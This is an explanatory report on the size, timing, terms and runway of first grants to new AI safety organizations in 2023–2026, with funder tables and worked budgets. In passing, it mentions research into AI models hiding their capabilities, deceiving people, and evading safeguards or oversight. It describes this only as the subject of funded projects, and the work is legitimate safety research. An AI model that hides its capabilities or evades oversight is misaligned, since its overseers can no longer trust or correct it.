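# Size, duration and terms of first grants to new AI safety organizations

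## What is a first grant, and what does it commit each side to?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of this work happens at AI companies and universities. Much of the rest happens at small independent organizations, many of them nonprofits, which get most of their money from about a dozen philanthropic funders.

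A first grant is the first substantial outside funding that a new AI safety organization receives to operate. It covers salaries, computing, rent and legal costs. A personal stipend doesn't count, even if it comes from the same funder. For example, BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026, offers Seed Grants to people starting a new project or organization, and these can be first grants. It also pays some individuals while they move into the field, but those payments are personal stipends.

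An organization's burn rate is the amount it spends in a month, and its runway is the number of months it can operate before its money runs out. An organization with $600,000 that spends $50,000 a month has a runway of 12 months. This calculation assumes constant spending, so a new organization that hires as it goes will run out sooner than its spending in the first few months suggests.

A grant gives the funder no shares or repayment, unlike an investment. Both sides also take on obligations, so it isn't a plain gift. These obligations begin at different times, and a founder can easily mistake an encouraging email for a commitment.

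### From proposal to payment

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field and describes its procedure in unusual detail. Its *Grantmaking Process* divides the life of a grant into five stages. For example, two researchers in the United States might want $600,000 to spend a year testing whether language models hide what they can do.

Coefficient Giving usually finds potential grantees itself. A staff member, the grant investigator, talks to them and writes a short note asking senior colleagues whether the idea deserves a closer look. Coefficient also holds open calls, such as *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026 and invites founders to propose new AI safety organizations. Neither side has promised anything at this point, and the *Frequently Asked Questions* for Tailwind applicants says the team doesn't expect to answer every submission.

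Coefficient then investigates, asking the founders what they would do, why it would matter, what could go wrong and how much money they want. It also asks how they would use grants of different sizes, so they need to prepare more than one budget. A typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the founders' time. Complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months.

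The budget deserves care because it constrains the organization after the grant is made. Coefficient Giving typically limits indirect costs (shared overhead that belongs to no single project) to 15% of direct costs, or 10% at universities, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* for grantees. Founders who later want to make significant changes to the budget or program of work must ask their program officer, and Coefficient sometimes has to amend the grant documents.

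If the investigator still likes the project, senior staff decide within a week or two whether to approve it conditionally. The approval email doesn't legally guarantee payment. Coefficient Giving generally recommends grants to a partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the Good Ventures Foundation, which runs its own legal checks before committing the money. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone.

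Some funders' announcements are less firm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grant rounds for wealthy donors, withdrew a recommendation in October 2026, three days after publishing it, because it objected to the recipient's public statements. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an early grant had already gone out and the donors declined to pay the rest.

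Due diligence means the compliance checks a funder must finish before it pays. For a registered US charity, Coefficient Giving typically only confirms the charity's status in the tax authority's database. For a nonprofit abroad, the partner must establish either that the organization is equivalent to a US charity or that someone will supervise the spending, which commonly takes 45 to 90 days. An organization doesn't need charitable status to receive the money, but it must legally exist and have a bank account in its own name.

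Founders who have neither can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers the grant for them, usually for a fee. Coefficient Giving will give its smallest Tailwind grants to individuals or teams without a legal entity or a sponsor. It expects one or the other only when they ask for larger launch funding.

The grant agreement makes the founders' promises definite. It sets an effective date, and expenses from before that date don't count toward the grant, so a founder who hires someone after conditional approval must cover any earlier wages herself. Most agreements also set a termination date, by which the founders must finish the work and either spend the money or formally commit it, for instance by signing a contract. They must return whatever is left unless Coefficient grants an extension, which they have to request at least a month ahead. The funder commits to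 the agreed sum but not to another grant.

In 2024, the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits, 40 for nonprofits elsewhere and 76 for universities outside the United States. For the two researchers, Coefficient Giving's stages would add up to a wait of between two months and a little over four, from the start of the investigation to payment.

Those timings may already be out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) describes shorter investigations and a rule that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. It gives the example of a $10 million grant approved 12 days after the first conversation. That grant went to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, so 12 days is a poor guide for unknown founders.

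Some funders pay the whole grant at once. BlueDot Impact pays its Rapid Grants, which are up to $20,000, as a lump sum after any required checks. Other funders pay in tranches, instalments that often depend on a condition. For example, the DIV Fund, which supports international development projects rather than AI safety, ties its money to milestones. According to its *What We Fund*, it agrees the milestones and budget with the applicant before the grant begins. A founder paid in tranches has a shorter assured runway than the full grant amount implies.

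### Spending, reporting and renewal

How freely the founders can spend depends on the type of grant. A restricted grant may go only toward a stated project or purpose, while general operating support, which some funders call "general support", may fund any of the organization's charitable work. Good Ventures' public list, *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*, includes both types. In June 2025 the foundation gave BlueDot $25.6 million labeled "General Support" and gave ML4Good, another training group, $955,000 for "AI Safety Bootcamps". Coefficient Giving tells holders of restricted grants that, in contrast to general support, they must return money left unused at the end of the grant or request an extension.

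Coefficient Giving doesn't ask for formal written reports by default. The law sometimes requires them, typically for grants to individuals, for-profit companies, foreign groups without US tax-exempt status, and work that involves lobbying. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation sometimes collects reports for its own compliance, but Coefficient usually doesn't see them and advises grantees to spend minimal time on them.

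The investigator wants a conversation or a short form, commonly every six months, about progress, difficulties and any doubts that came up at approval. Small grants may involve no check-ins. The funder scrutinizes the work at renewal, though a founder could mistake the informality before then for a lack of scrutiny.

A renewal is a further grant from the same funder, made as the first one nears its end. An extension gives more time but no more money. At Coefficient Giving, a grant eligible for renewal goes through a new investigation much like the original, with more attention to what the organization has achieved since. This investigation sometimes takes less time than the first. The founders have to apply again while running the organization and paying its staff.

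Grantees don't always have to wait until their first grant ends to ask for more money. Coefficient Giving tells Tailwind founders to come back whenever the work is going well, even within three months of the first payment. This helps teams whose ideas show early promise more than teams whose first result takes a year.

### Why the first funder matters so much

A company can also fail when an investor leaves, but if it has something to sell, customers' payments cover part of its costs and show the next investor that somebody wants the product. A research nonprofit that gives its findings away has neither that income nor that evidence of demand. Coefficient Giving tells would-be founders that nonprofits have no "increasing revenue" to show them whether something is working, and that the outcome they want, preventing a catastrophe, is close to impossible to measure.

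A second funder has to judge the organization by its papers, the people it has managed to hire, and probably the first funder's opinion, all of which depend heavily on the first grant. If the organization became a for-profit, sales would help pay the staff, but Coefficient points out that revenue won't necessarily reflect the effect on safety.

The first grant may also decide whether the organization exists. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism, argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs, and that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. This is plausible, but EA Funds wrote it while raising money for a new fund and doesn't say how many founders gave up.

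Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents the research group Timaeus as a success story. Manifund is a platform that lets chosen individuals give away donors' money, and four of them supplied Timaeus's initial $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus grew and eventually merged with Resolution, a new alignment research organization that received $160 million from Coefficient. That money went to a much larger undertaking under a different leader, Geoffrey Irving. Manifund was also fundraising when it told this story, and it picked the case because it turned out well. The case shows that a small first grant can keep a team going long enough for bigger funders to take an interest, but not how often that happens.

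### Who gives the money

Seven funders come up repeatedly in accounts of first grants. The figures below come from Manifund's bulletin as of November 1, 2026. Only some are reported totals, and the last column gives the basis for each 2026 figure.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | The funder's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target in hiring materials since taken down |
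| SFF | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45M | Its own expectation for its first round |
| BlueDot Impact | almost none | $11M | $9.15M reported by November 1, projected to year end |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | $7.05M reported by November 1, projected to year end |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | $1.2M | $4M | The balance left when the fund closed |

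Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its billion-dollar figure is for commitments, some of which run for years. For example, Coefficient lists among its recent grants more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an established safety laboratory. Coefficient says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The $409 million in the table is Manifund's tally of two of Coefficient's funds and covers a somewhat different set of grants.

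Longview advises large donors and directs most of its funding by recommending grants to them. It finds most grantees through its own research and had no open call in November, so a new founder can't simply apply.

The main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time recommenders evaluate the applications, and around 40 other people can approve quicker "Speculation Grants" between rounds. An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in the main round. SFF had expected to distribute $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds, but the main round alone came to $63 million, and the results of three smaller rounds are still to come.

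Lightcone Commons began in July 2026. Oliver Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), explains that evaluators rank projects, and donors decide which evaluators to follow or rank projects themselves. Donors who want the same project split the cost. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. Once a round closes, each donor commits to paying within two months, and Lightcone bars those who miss the deadline from future rounds. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated the first round at around $20 million. By November, Lightcone expected $45 million but had published no results.

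BlueDot Impact's total consists almost entirely of career grants and small project grants. It excludes Seed Grants, the program closest to a first grant. BlueDot reports $1.5 million in Seed Grants across 19 awards.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, and EA Funds credits it with the first check for many organizations. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the outgoing lead writes that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable, and that many of the grants he most wanted to make were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. These were grants to individuals, to for-profits or for work close to policy. About a quarter of the remaining money seeds a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and most of the rest goes out through Lightcone Commons, so that sum appears twice in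 the table. LTFF grantees have to seek renewals elsewhere.

The 2026 figures for all 13 funders in the bulletin's main table add up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient accounts for a little over half. That share understates how concentrated the funding is, because Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of SFF's main round and, like Tallinn, is a donor to Lightcone Commons. A founder whom Coefficient turns down can still apply to SFF or Lightcone, where different people will judge the proposal, but part of the money would come from Moskovitz there too.

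## How much money do new AI safety organizations get first, and for how long?

In autumn 2026, the founder of a new AI safety organization could apply for anything from $5,000 to more than $200 million. Most funders that say how long their money should last give a figure between six months and three years. Both ranges come from invitations to apply. The amounts new organizations actually received are much harder to find, and the few on record range from $143,000 to $160 million.

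### What funders offer

Coefficient Giving supplies over half of the field's money, so its terms matter most to a new founder. For Project Tailwind, it offers three bands of funding. Pre-seed funding gives founders time to develop an idea, build a team and test their approach, usually through a research or planning grant. Seed funding lets a founding team launch an organization and expand it. Scale funding covers much larger bets on a new organization with an exceptional team or an established one that wants to grow.

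Pre-seed founders can also use the time to find out whether their organization should exist. Coefficient strongly recommends that they talk to people already working on the problem, and it will consider funding a new team inside an existing organization instead of a new organization.

Two earlier calls, from when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, give a baseline. The first was for work on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and company practices that might reduce the risks. In its *Request for proposals*, Open Philanthropy said it typically preferred to start new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It would consider a renewal, possibly larger, once it had seen some results. If clear evidence of success came early, it might offer a top-up grant (extra money before the first grant ended). An AI-generated listing, *Request for Proposals*, gave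 the same range for a January 2026 deadline, so these terms seem to have lasted until shortly before Tailwind.

The other call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), was for technical research. It offered $50,000 to $5 million, and the funder expected to spend about $40 million in five months. The call gave six months to two years as the typical length of a single project, but no length for a grant to start an organization.

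Several smaller funders also support new projects. Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organizations, has a seed funding circle of donors who can each give at least $15,000 a year. While recruiting members for a round in February 2025, it suggested that around $50,000 to $300,000 could launch a new nonprofit. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, describes its terms in *Secure AI Grant*. The summer edition of Manifund's funder bulletin gives the range for the now-closed Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

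| Program | Date of terms | Amount | Intended duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance call | 2024 to January 2026 | $200,000–$2M a year | 1–2 years | Open Philanthropy |
| Technical safety call | Early 2025 | $50,000–$5M | 6 months–2 years for single projects | Open Philanthropy |
| Catalyze seed circle | Early 2025 | About $50,000–$300,000 | | Catalyze Impact |
| Foresight Secure AI grants | November 2025 | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Short-term or multi-year | Foresight Institute |
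| LTFF | Mid-2026, before it closed | $5,000–$200,000 | | Manifund |
| Tailwind pre-seed | September 2026 | $200,000–$2M | 9–18 months | Coefficient Giving |
| Tailwind seed | September 2026 | $2M–$20M | 18–36 months | Coefficient Giving |
| Tailwind scale | September 2026 | $20M to over $200M | | Coefficient Giving |

Only the Tailwind and Catalyze rows describe money meant mainly for founders. The governance range applied to all first-time Open Philanthropy grantees, including long-established institutions. For governance work, Open Philanthropy typically didn't fund new organizations with several objectives, though it would consider one built around a single well-defined project. The technical range was even broader. Its lower end included researchers who only needed to pay for access to AI models, while anyone starting a research organization faced a higher bar and more due diligence.

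Catalyze's figure is also less certain than it looks, because joining the circle doesn't oblige members to give anything. They decide for themselves what to give or defer to an independent expert. Catalyze planned two rounds a year with three to six proposals in each, so the circle would consider at most 12 organizations a year.

### What the Tailwind bands allow each month

How much an organization can spend each month depends on the grant's length as well as its size. If the smallest Tailwind grants in each band are also the shortest, and the largest are the longest, a pre-seed organization can spend an average of about $22,000 a month ($200,000 over nine months) to $111,000 a month ($2 million over 18 months). A seed organization can spend from about $111,000 a month (also $2 million over 18 months) to $556,000 a month ($20 million over three years).

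Coefficient Giving doesn't say that size and length go together in this way. A founder who had to spread $200,000 over 18 months would have about $11,000 a month, while one who received $2 million for nine months could spend about $222,000 a month. Because monthly budgets within the pre-seed band could differ twentyfold, readers can infer very little about what an organization can afford from the fact that it received a pre-seed grant.

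### The small end of the market

Founders who need less than $200,000 have mostly had to look beyond the major funders. In its governance call, Open Philanthropy said it would prefer other funders to take on projects costing under $200,000 a year, though it would still consider a small proposal that others had rejected. LTFF went further in a late 2024 appeal for donations, writing that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. LTFF had a fundraising interest in stressing this gap, but Open Philanthropy's terms support its claim.

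LTFF budgeted roughly $100,000 for a year of one person's work, so its largest usual grant, $200,000, was enough to fund two people for a year or one person for two years. That amount suited a pilot better than an organization with staff, an office and a large computing bill.

LTFF is closed, but some other funders remain. BlueDot Impact's 19 Seed Grants average about $79,000 each. A $1 million round run with Manifund offers $5,000 to $50,000, which might cover a few months of one founder's time. Foresight awards $4.5 to $5.5 million a year in total, but in late 2025 it was changing the program's focus and planned to fund only a few exceptional projects. Lightcone Commons has no comparable published range. Its first round closed to applicants on August 23, 2026, and in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026) expected the second to finish in January.

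Catalyze Impact introduced eleven organizations from its 2024/25 winter program and described the funding they wanted. Lyra Research, which planned to automate safety research with existing AI models, sought $100,000 for six months. More Light, a nonprofit that protects whistleblowers at AI companies, wanted around $700,000 for its first year. Wiser Human, which tests safeguards against AI systems that try to evade them, sought $400,000. Anchor Research, which studies how AI agents behave over days or weeks, said it could use $50,000 to $200,000.

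Several of these requests did not clearly suit any one funder. Lyra's works out to exactly $200,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy wanted other funders to support requests below that amount. More Light's was more than twice the top of Catalyze's range. It was the right size for the governance call, but a new organization also had to persuade Open Philanthropy that its aims were narrow enough.

The largest request came from TamperSec, a hardware company that builds tamper-detecting enclosures for AI servers. It could use up to $1.5 million in investment plus another $500,000 for a transparency project. That is close to the top of today's pre-seed band. The term "new organization" covers everything from a single researcher to a team building prototypes.

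### First grants on record

Grant databases rarely record whether a grant was the recipient's first. SFF's public list, for example, gives the round, the donor, the organization, the amount, the charity that receives the money and the purpose. A small grant to an unfamiliar organization may therefore not be its first.

Longterm Wiki lists two grants that could be first grants, but neither entry includes enough information to tell. Open Philanthropy gave Kairos $886,285 in October 2024 to support AI safety groups, according to *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support*, the wiki's copy of a database entry. The Agent Foundations Field Network received $79,000 in 2025 through Ashgro, its fiscal sponsor, according to the wiki's copy of SFF's list.

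The table below includes only organizations for which there is some direct evidence that the money came at the start. A blank means no duration is public.

| Organization | First funding | Date | Duration | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Hub | $203,959 in two grants | Undated | | Open Philanthropy |
| Apollo Research | $1,535,480 | June 2023 | | Open Philanthropy |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | August 2023 | | Four Manifund regrantors |
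| Luthien | Undisclosed, under $500,000 | About early 2025 | | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund |
| Resolution | $160M, of which $108M is unconditional | July 2026 | | Coefficient Giving |
| Sampura Research | $6.5M raised in total | 2026 | 18 months for Coefficient's part | Coefficient Giving and others |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10M | 2026 | | Coefficient Giving |

Apollo Research is the clearest case. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* describes a grant for the startup costs of a new organization that would study whether AI models are deceptive. Open Philanthropy later gave Apollo $2,178,700 in general support, about 1.4 times the first grant.

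Timaeus, another technical research group, started two months after Apollo got its first grant, with less than a tenth as much money. Open Philanthropy later gave Timaeus two grants totaling $1,557,000 for operating expenses, almost the same amount as Apollo's first grant. The difference between their first grants probably has something to do with which funder each group approached first, since Manifund's regrantors have small budgets and Open Philanthropy preferred large grants. It might equally reflect the size of the two teams or how ready they were to hire.

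Open Philanthropy paid AI Safety Hub's initial development costs and the wages of several contractors. Its two grants totaled $203,959, so the first was smaller than that. Luthien, a nonprofit that builds tools for controlling untrusted AI systems, was seeking $500,000 and said its seed grant covered part of that, so the grant must have been under $500,000. No more precise figure is public.

The three 2026 entries are much larger, and each needs a qualification. Two former Google researchers founded Sampura Research to combine human and AI judgment in AI oversight. According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, they had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. Coefficient Giving was funding the work for the next 18 months, but the article doesn't give its share. Excluding the pledges, Sampura could spend about $361,000 a month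 if the money had to last exactly 18 months, which is well within Tailwind's seed band.

Tsimerman's $10 million grant went toward an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. This is evidently the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Hemmadi (2026) reported in September that Tsimerman will be its scientific director. Coefficient Giving calls the grant "initial", which suggests it expects to give more.

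Resolution's $160 million grant is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the nonprofit's creation to June 2026, a month before the announcement. Resolution names Coefficient as its only funder at the start in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, so this was a first grant. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

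But $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs, and Resolution will pass a small part of the rest on to other researchers. Resolution also merged with Timaeus, so it didn't have to build everything from nothing.

Six known amounts are too few for a useful median. The largest is more than a thousand times the smallest, and Resolution accounts for about 90% of the total. The amounts come from announcements, news coverage and a few database entries with unusually helpful descriptions, so organizations with large or notable grants are more likely to appear.

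### How much first grants grew by 2026

The largest grants have clearly grown. Coefficient Giving says that 2026 accounts for most of the grants above $20 million it has made to reduce global catastrophic risks. That category includes work on pandemics, and some of the money went to established organizations, such as Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI and got a $68 million renewal over three years. Still, the public record from 2023 shows no new AI safety organization starting with $10 million, let alone $160 million.

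The advertised maximum grant has grown fivefold in amount but only by half in length. A first-time governance grantee on the usual terms could receive at most $4 million over two years, or about $167,000 a month. A Tailwind seed grant can reach $20 million over three years, or about $556,000 a month. Most of the extra money therefore goes toward faster spending, on more staff or computing, and much less toward a longer runway.

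This comparison isn't exact because Tailwind accepts technical projects, which often need expensive computing, while much of the governance call was for people writing about policy. The 2025 technical call offered up to $5 million, so the ceiling for technical founders rose fourfold.

The lower end has barely changed, since Tailwind's minimum of $200,000 equals one year of funding at the bottom of the governance range. A founder who gets the minimum for nine months can spend slightly more each month than one who gets $200,000 for a year, but has to ask for more money sooner. A pre-seed founder at the top of the band would have $111,000 a month, less than the best-funded newcomers under the governance call. The larger sums are in the seed band, and to get them a founder must convince Coefficient that the organization is ready to launch.

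Coefficient Giving has also become more willing to fund new organizations. In October 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it raised the bar for its governance call because it had more strong applications than its staff could handle. Two years later, it is running a call specifically for founders, sending out talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals. This change may matter more to a typical founder than the higher ceiling, since people the old call would have excluded can now apply.

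Coefficient gives several reasons for spending more. Many experts, including the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking, now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected. Coefficient also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organizations to be large enough to use those donors' money well. It argues that money today is worth more to organizations than the same sum in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

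Funders sometimes encourage applicants to ask for more. Rishub Jain, one of Sampura's founders, first asked Coefficient for a small grant to cover research expenses. Jake Mendel, a program officer there, told reporters that "we encouraged him to come back with a more ambitious proposal". A founder who bases her budget on what earlier organizations received might therefore ask for too little, at least from Coefficient.

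The recipients' credentials could also explain part of the increase. Tsimerman had won the Fields Medal, and Jain had worked on AlphaFold, the protein-folding project that led to a Nobel Prize, before joining Google DeepMind's safety team. People like this can ask for more money in any year, and Coefficient is trying to recruit founders from the leading AI companies. The 2026 grants are strong evidence that a few exceptional founders can now start with very large budgets. The pre-seed band is a better guide for unknown founders, though there's no public record yet of where in that band most awards fall.

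### What the public figures leave out

The most important omission is the applicants who got nothing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has announced the first 60 grantees of its Alignment Project, a research funding program, but a founder can't estimate her chances from a list of grantees alone. Chances at Tailwind are even harder to judge, because it's Coefficient's first call for founders and the funder doesn't know how many will apply. Coefficient automatically filters out proposals that appear AI-generated or have no direct link to catastrophic risks from AI, and it may stop taking submissions if too many arrive.

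Funders also keep some grants private. Manifund's bulletin counts 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, but its author couldn't establish how much the funder gave in unpublished grants. Politically sensitive work seems more likely to go unlisted, so the public record may be least reliable for new policy organizations.

The table of first grants also leaves out the newest rounds. Lightcone Commons has decided its first round, and SFF has published its main round for 2026, but neither is included. Coefficient's introduction to Tailwind lists no awards. These rounds could change the findings considerably, particularly for organizations that start with a few hundred thousand dollars.

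Co-funding causes a different problem, because a single entry may show only part of an organization's first budget. TamperSec, for instance, had four backers within months of starting full-time work: SFF, Catalyze, Impact Academy and a program at the startup incubator Entrepreneur First. Open Philanthropy also shared governance proposals with more than 20 other philanthropists, if the applicants agreed. It thought those donors would together probably give over $50 million to this area in 2024, but they didn't act on most of its recommendations. A founder whose proposal Open Philanthropy liked could still get several partial grants or none.

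An organization may not receive the full amount that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announces for it. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, of which $8.83 million, about a quarter, was matching pledges. The donor pays these only if the recipient meets the matching requirements, which is hard for a new organization with no other donors. Another $6.15 million had already gone out as Speculation Grants, so some recipients had been working for months with money that the announcement counted as part of the new round.

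New teams at existing organizations are almost completely missing from grant records. If a founder follows Coefficient's advice and pitches her project to an established laboratory, the grant will probably be listed under the laboratory's name. She needs salaries and computing as much as any other founder, but nobody searching a database could recognize the grant as her first.

An advertised range is a poor guide to the size of a typical award. The 2025 technical call offered $50,000 to $5 million, but LTFF wrote in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars. Apollo's $1.5 million fits that description.

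Manifund's bulletin credits Coefficient with about $400 million across those 226 grants in 2025, an average of $1.8 million. Calculated the same way, SFF's 89 grants averaged about $390,000 and Manifund's 234 averaged about $26,000. These figures include renewals for established organizations, and a few very large grants raise Coefficient's average. SFF's figure also includes work outside AI, which *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts at around $5 million of the $34 million. The averages are too crude to predict any particular first grant, but they give a rough sense of how much funders differ. A founder who needs $1.5 million would need about four average SFF grants or one slightly below-average Coefficient grant.

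## How many months of research does a first grant buy?

How long a grant lasts depends on its size, when staff start work, what they cost, and how much is spent on computing and administration. For example, a hypothetical organization might receive a first grant of $1.2 million, near the middle of the pre-seed range that Coefficient Giving advertises for 9 to 18 months of work.

### A worked budget

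The money goes through a fiscal sponsor that charges 8%, or $96,000, which leaves $1,104,000. Two founders start in month 1, and two researchers join at the beginning of month 5. Everyone earns $150,000 a year. Employment costs, such as payroll taxes, pensions and insurance, add 20%, so each person costs $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month. The organization also spends $15,000 a month on computing and $5,000 a month on overheads, such as rent and software.

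For the first four months, the organization spends $30,000 a month on the founders and $20,000 on everything else, or $50,000 in total. That uses $200,000 and leaves $904,000. From month 5 the four staff cost $60,000 a month, so total spending rises to $80,000 a month. At that rate the remaining money lasts another 11.3 months, so the grant lasts 15.3 months altogether.

The table shows the same calculation alongside one with salaries of $300,000.

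| Step | $150,000 salaries | $300,000 salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Grant after the 8% fee | $1,104,000 | $1,104,000 |
| Monthly cost of one person (salary × 1.2 ÷ 12) | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Monthly spending in months 1–4 (two people + $20,000) | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Money left after month 4 | $904,000 | $784,000 |
| Monthly spending from month 5 (four people + $20,000) | $80,000 | $140,000 |
| Further months | 11.3 | 5.6 |
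| Total runway | 15.3 months | 9.6 months |

Doubling the salaries shortens the runway by a little over a third, because the fee, computing and overheads stay the same. The amount of work falls further, from about 53 person-months (15.3 for each founder and 11.3 for each researcher) to about 30. Higher pay may still be worth it if it attracts people who get much more done. But to keep a runway of 15.3 months at $300,000, the founders would need a grant of about $2.07 million, slightly above the pre-seed maximum.

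At the opening rate of $50,000 a month, $1,104,000 looks like 22 months of money, almost seven more than the founders really have.

### When the founders have to apply again

The renewal deadline is the last month in which founders can apply for more money and still expect a decision before they start spending the reserve for closing the organization. It equals the runway minus the funder's decision time and the reserve. The table uses a reserve of two months' spending and shows time in months from the start of the grant.

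| Funder's decision time | $150,000 salaries | $300,000 salaries |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 15.3 − 1.5 − 2 = 11.8 | 9.6 − 1.5 − 2 = 6.1 |
| 3 months | 15.3 − 3 − 2 = 10.3 | 9.6 − 3 − 2 = 4.6 |
| 6 months | 15.3 − 6 − 2 = 7.3 | 9.6 − 6 − 2 = 1.6 |

If the funder takes six months, the founders on lower salaries must apply when their researchers have worked for only 3.3 months. They might have some early results by then, but probably not a finished paper. The founders on higher salaries must apply during their second month, before their researchers have arrived, so they would have almost nothing to add to their original proposal.

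If the decision took six weeks, as long as Resolution waited for its $160 million, both deadlines would fall 4.5 months later. At the lower salaries, the founders would need about $390,000 more in their first grant to gain as much time. A slow funder could therefore help its grantees considerably by deciding faster, without giving them more money.

Manifund's *Find Funding Fast* points out that some AI safety funders decide in days and others take months. Assuming a six-month wait isn't unusually pessimistic. According to Manifund's funder bulletin, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round closed on April 22 and its recommendations came out on September 30, more than five months later. The head of the organization that runs the round acknowledged delays. Lightcone Commons expected to make its first recommendations around October 23, two months after applications closed. It hadn't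 published them by November 1, though at least one applicant had heard that it would get money. Lightcone's founder hopes to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks once it runs monthly rounds, perhaps in early 2027.

For Tailwind, Coefficient Giving says only that it aims to decide quickly after a pitch meeting. It promises decisions within three months on two of its other open calls, which cover training programs, events and similar work.

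The fastest grants tend to be small. Manifund says one of its regrantors has made decisions in under a week, and that it can wire the money within three days of a decision. But the totals in Manifund's bulletin imply that its 144 grants in 2025 averaged about $42,000, which would fund the four-person team for only 16 days.

At Coefficient, nonprofits typically receive payment three to six weeks after the decision, so cautious founders would apply about a month earlier than the table suggests.

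### How real budgets compare

Few new organizations publish itemized budgets. The most useful one comes from a 2024 funding request, Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. Timaeus was already about a year old and wanted $670,000 for eight months of further work:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Researchers (equivalent to 3.4 full-time staff) | $355,000 |
| Core team and support (1.8 full-time staff) | $145,000 |
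| Computing | $55,000 |
| Travel and retreats | $30,000 |
| Fiscal sponsorship and buffer | $85,000 |

This comes to about $84,000 a month, close to the invented organization's $80,000, but it pays for 5.2 people instead of four. Each costs about $12,000 a month, against $15,000 in the example. Timaeus had chosen to pay modestly. In early 2024, it described its pay as well below standard rates in AI safety research, and its job advertisement for late 2025 offered $70,000 to $140,000. The example's $150,000 is more than some small research groups pay.

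Timaeus budgeted less than $7,000 a month for computing, under half the $15,000 in the example. But $15,000 isn't extravagant for a team that uses AI models to do much of its research. Lyra Research, which had one founder, wanted $100,000 for six months, or almost $17,000 a month. Catalyze Impact says the money was largely for that kind of computing.

Timaeus's first proposal on Manifund was for a six-month project, with no other funding secured. It withdrew $144,650, according to the transactions listed for Hoogland (2026), its former executive director. Over six months, that would be about $24,000 a month, less than half of what the invented founders spend before they hire anyone. By mid-2024 Timaeus had secured $800,000 from several funders, enough to last from October 2023 to the end of 2024. That is almost the same runway as in the example, for two-thirds of the money.

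Apollo Research gave a simpler figure in 2023 of about $200,000 a year per person, including computing, pensions, insurance, travel, visas and office space. The invented organization spends $240,000 a year per person once all four staff are in place. Apollo had raised a little over $2 million, which it said would support its current team for about a year, but estimated it could productively spend $5–7 million.

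Apollo pointed out that Redwood Research started with $10 million and received another $10 million a year later, and that a second alignment nonprofit started with $14.5 million. So some new organizations received very large first grants well before 2026, though Apollo gives no dates for them.

Most new organizations have much less money. Catalyze Impact reports how much three organizations in its 2024/25 program first raised from its donors: nearly $190,000 for Luthien, $110,000 for Coordinal Research and $15,000 for Wiser Human. At the hypothetical founders' opening rate of $50,000 a month, these sums would last 3.8 months, 2.2 months and nine days. Yet Luthien's founder said that within three months of the program's end, he had more than a year of runway. He may have raised more by then, but he was probably also spending far less than $50,000 a month. Another small research group, Aether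 (2025), reported in July that it had about $200,000 to cover its costs until December 2025, including several months that had already passed.

The 8% sponsor fee is realistic. Ashgro specializes in AI safety projects, and its *FAQs* give a typical fee of 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size, staff numbers and complexity. This covers accounting, legal work and tax compliance. General sponsors can charge more. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* quotes 15% for projects that join after June 2026 and have no legal entity of their own, or 10% if Educopia only receives grants and passes them on. Superbloom (2026) also bills projects directly for anything beyond its standard services, so founders need to ask what the percentage includes.

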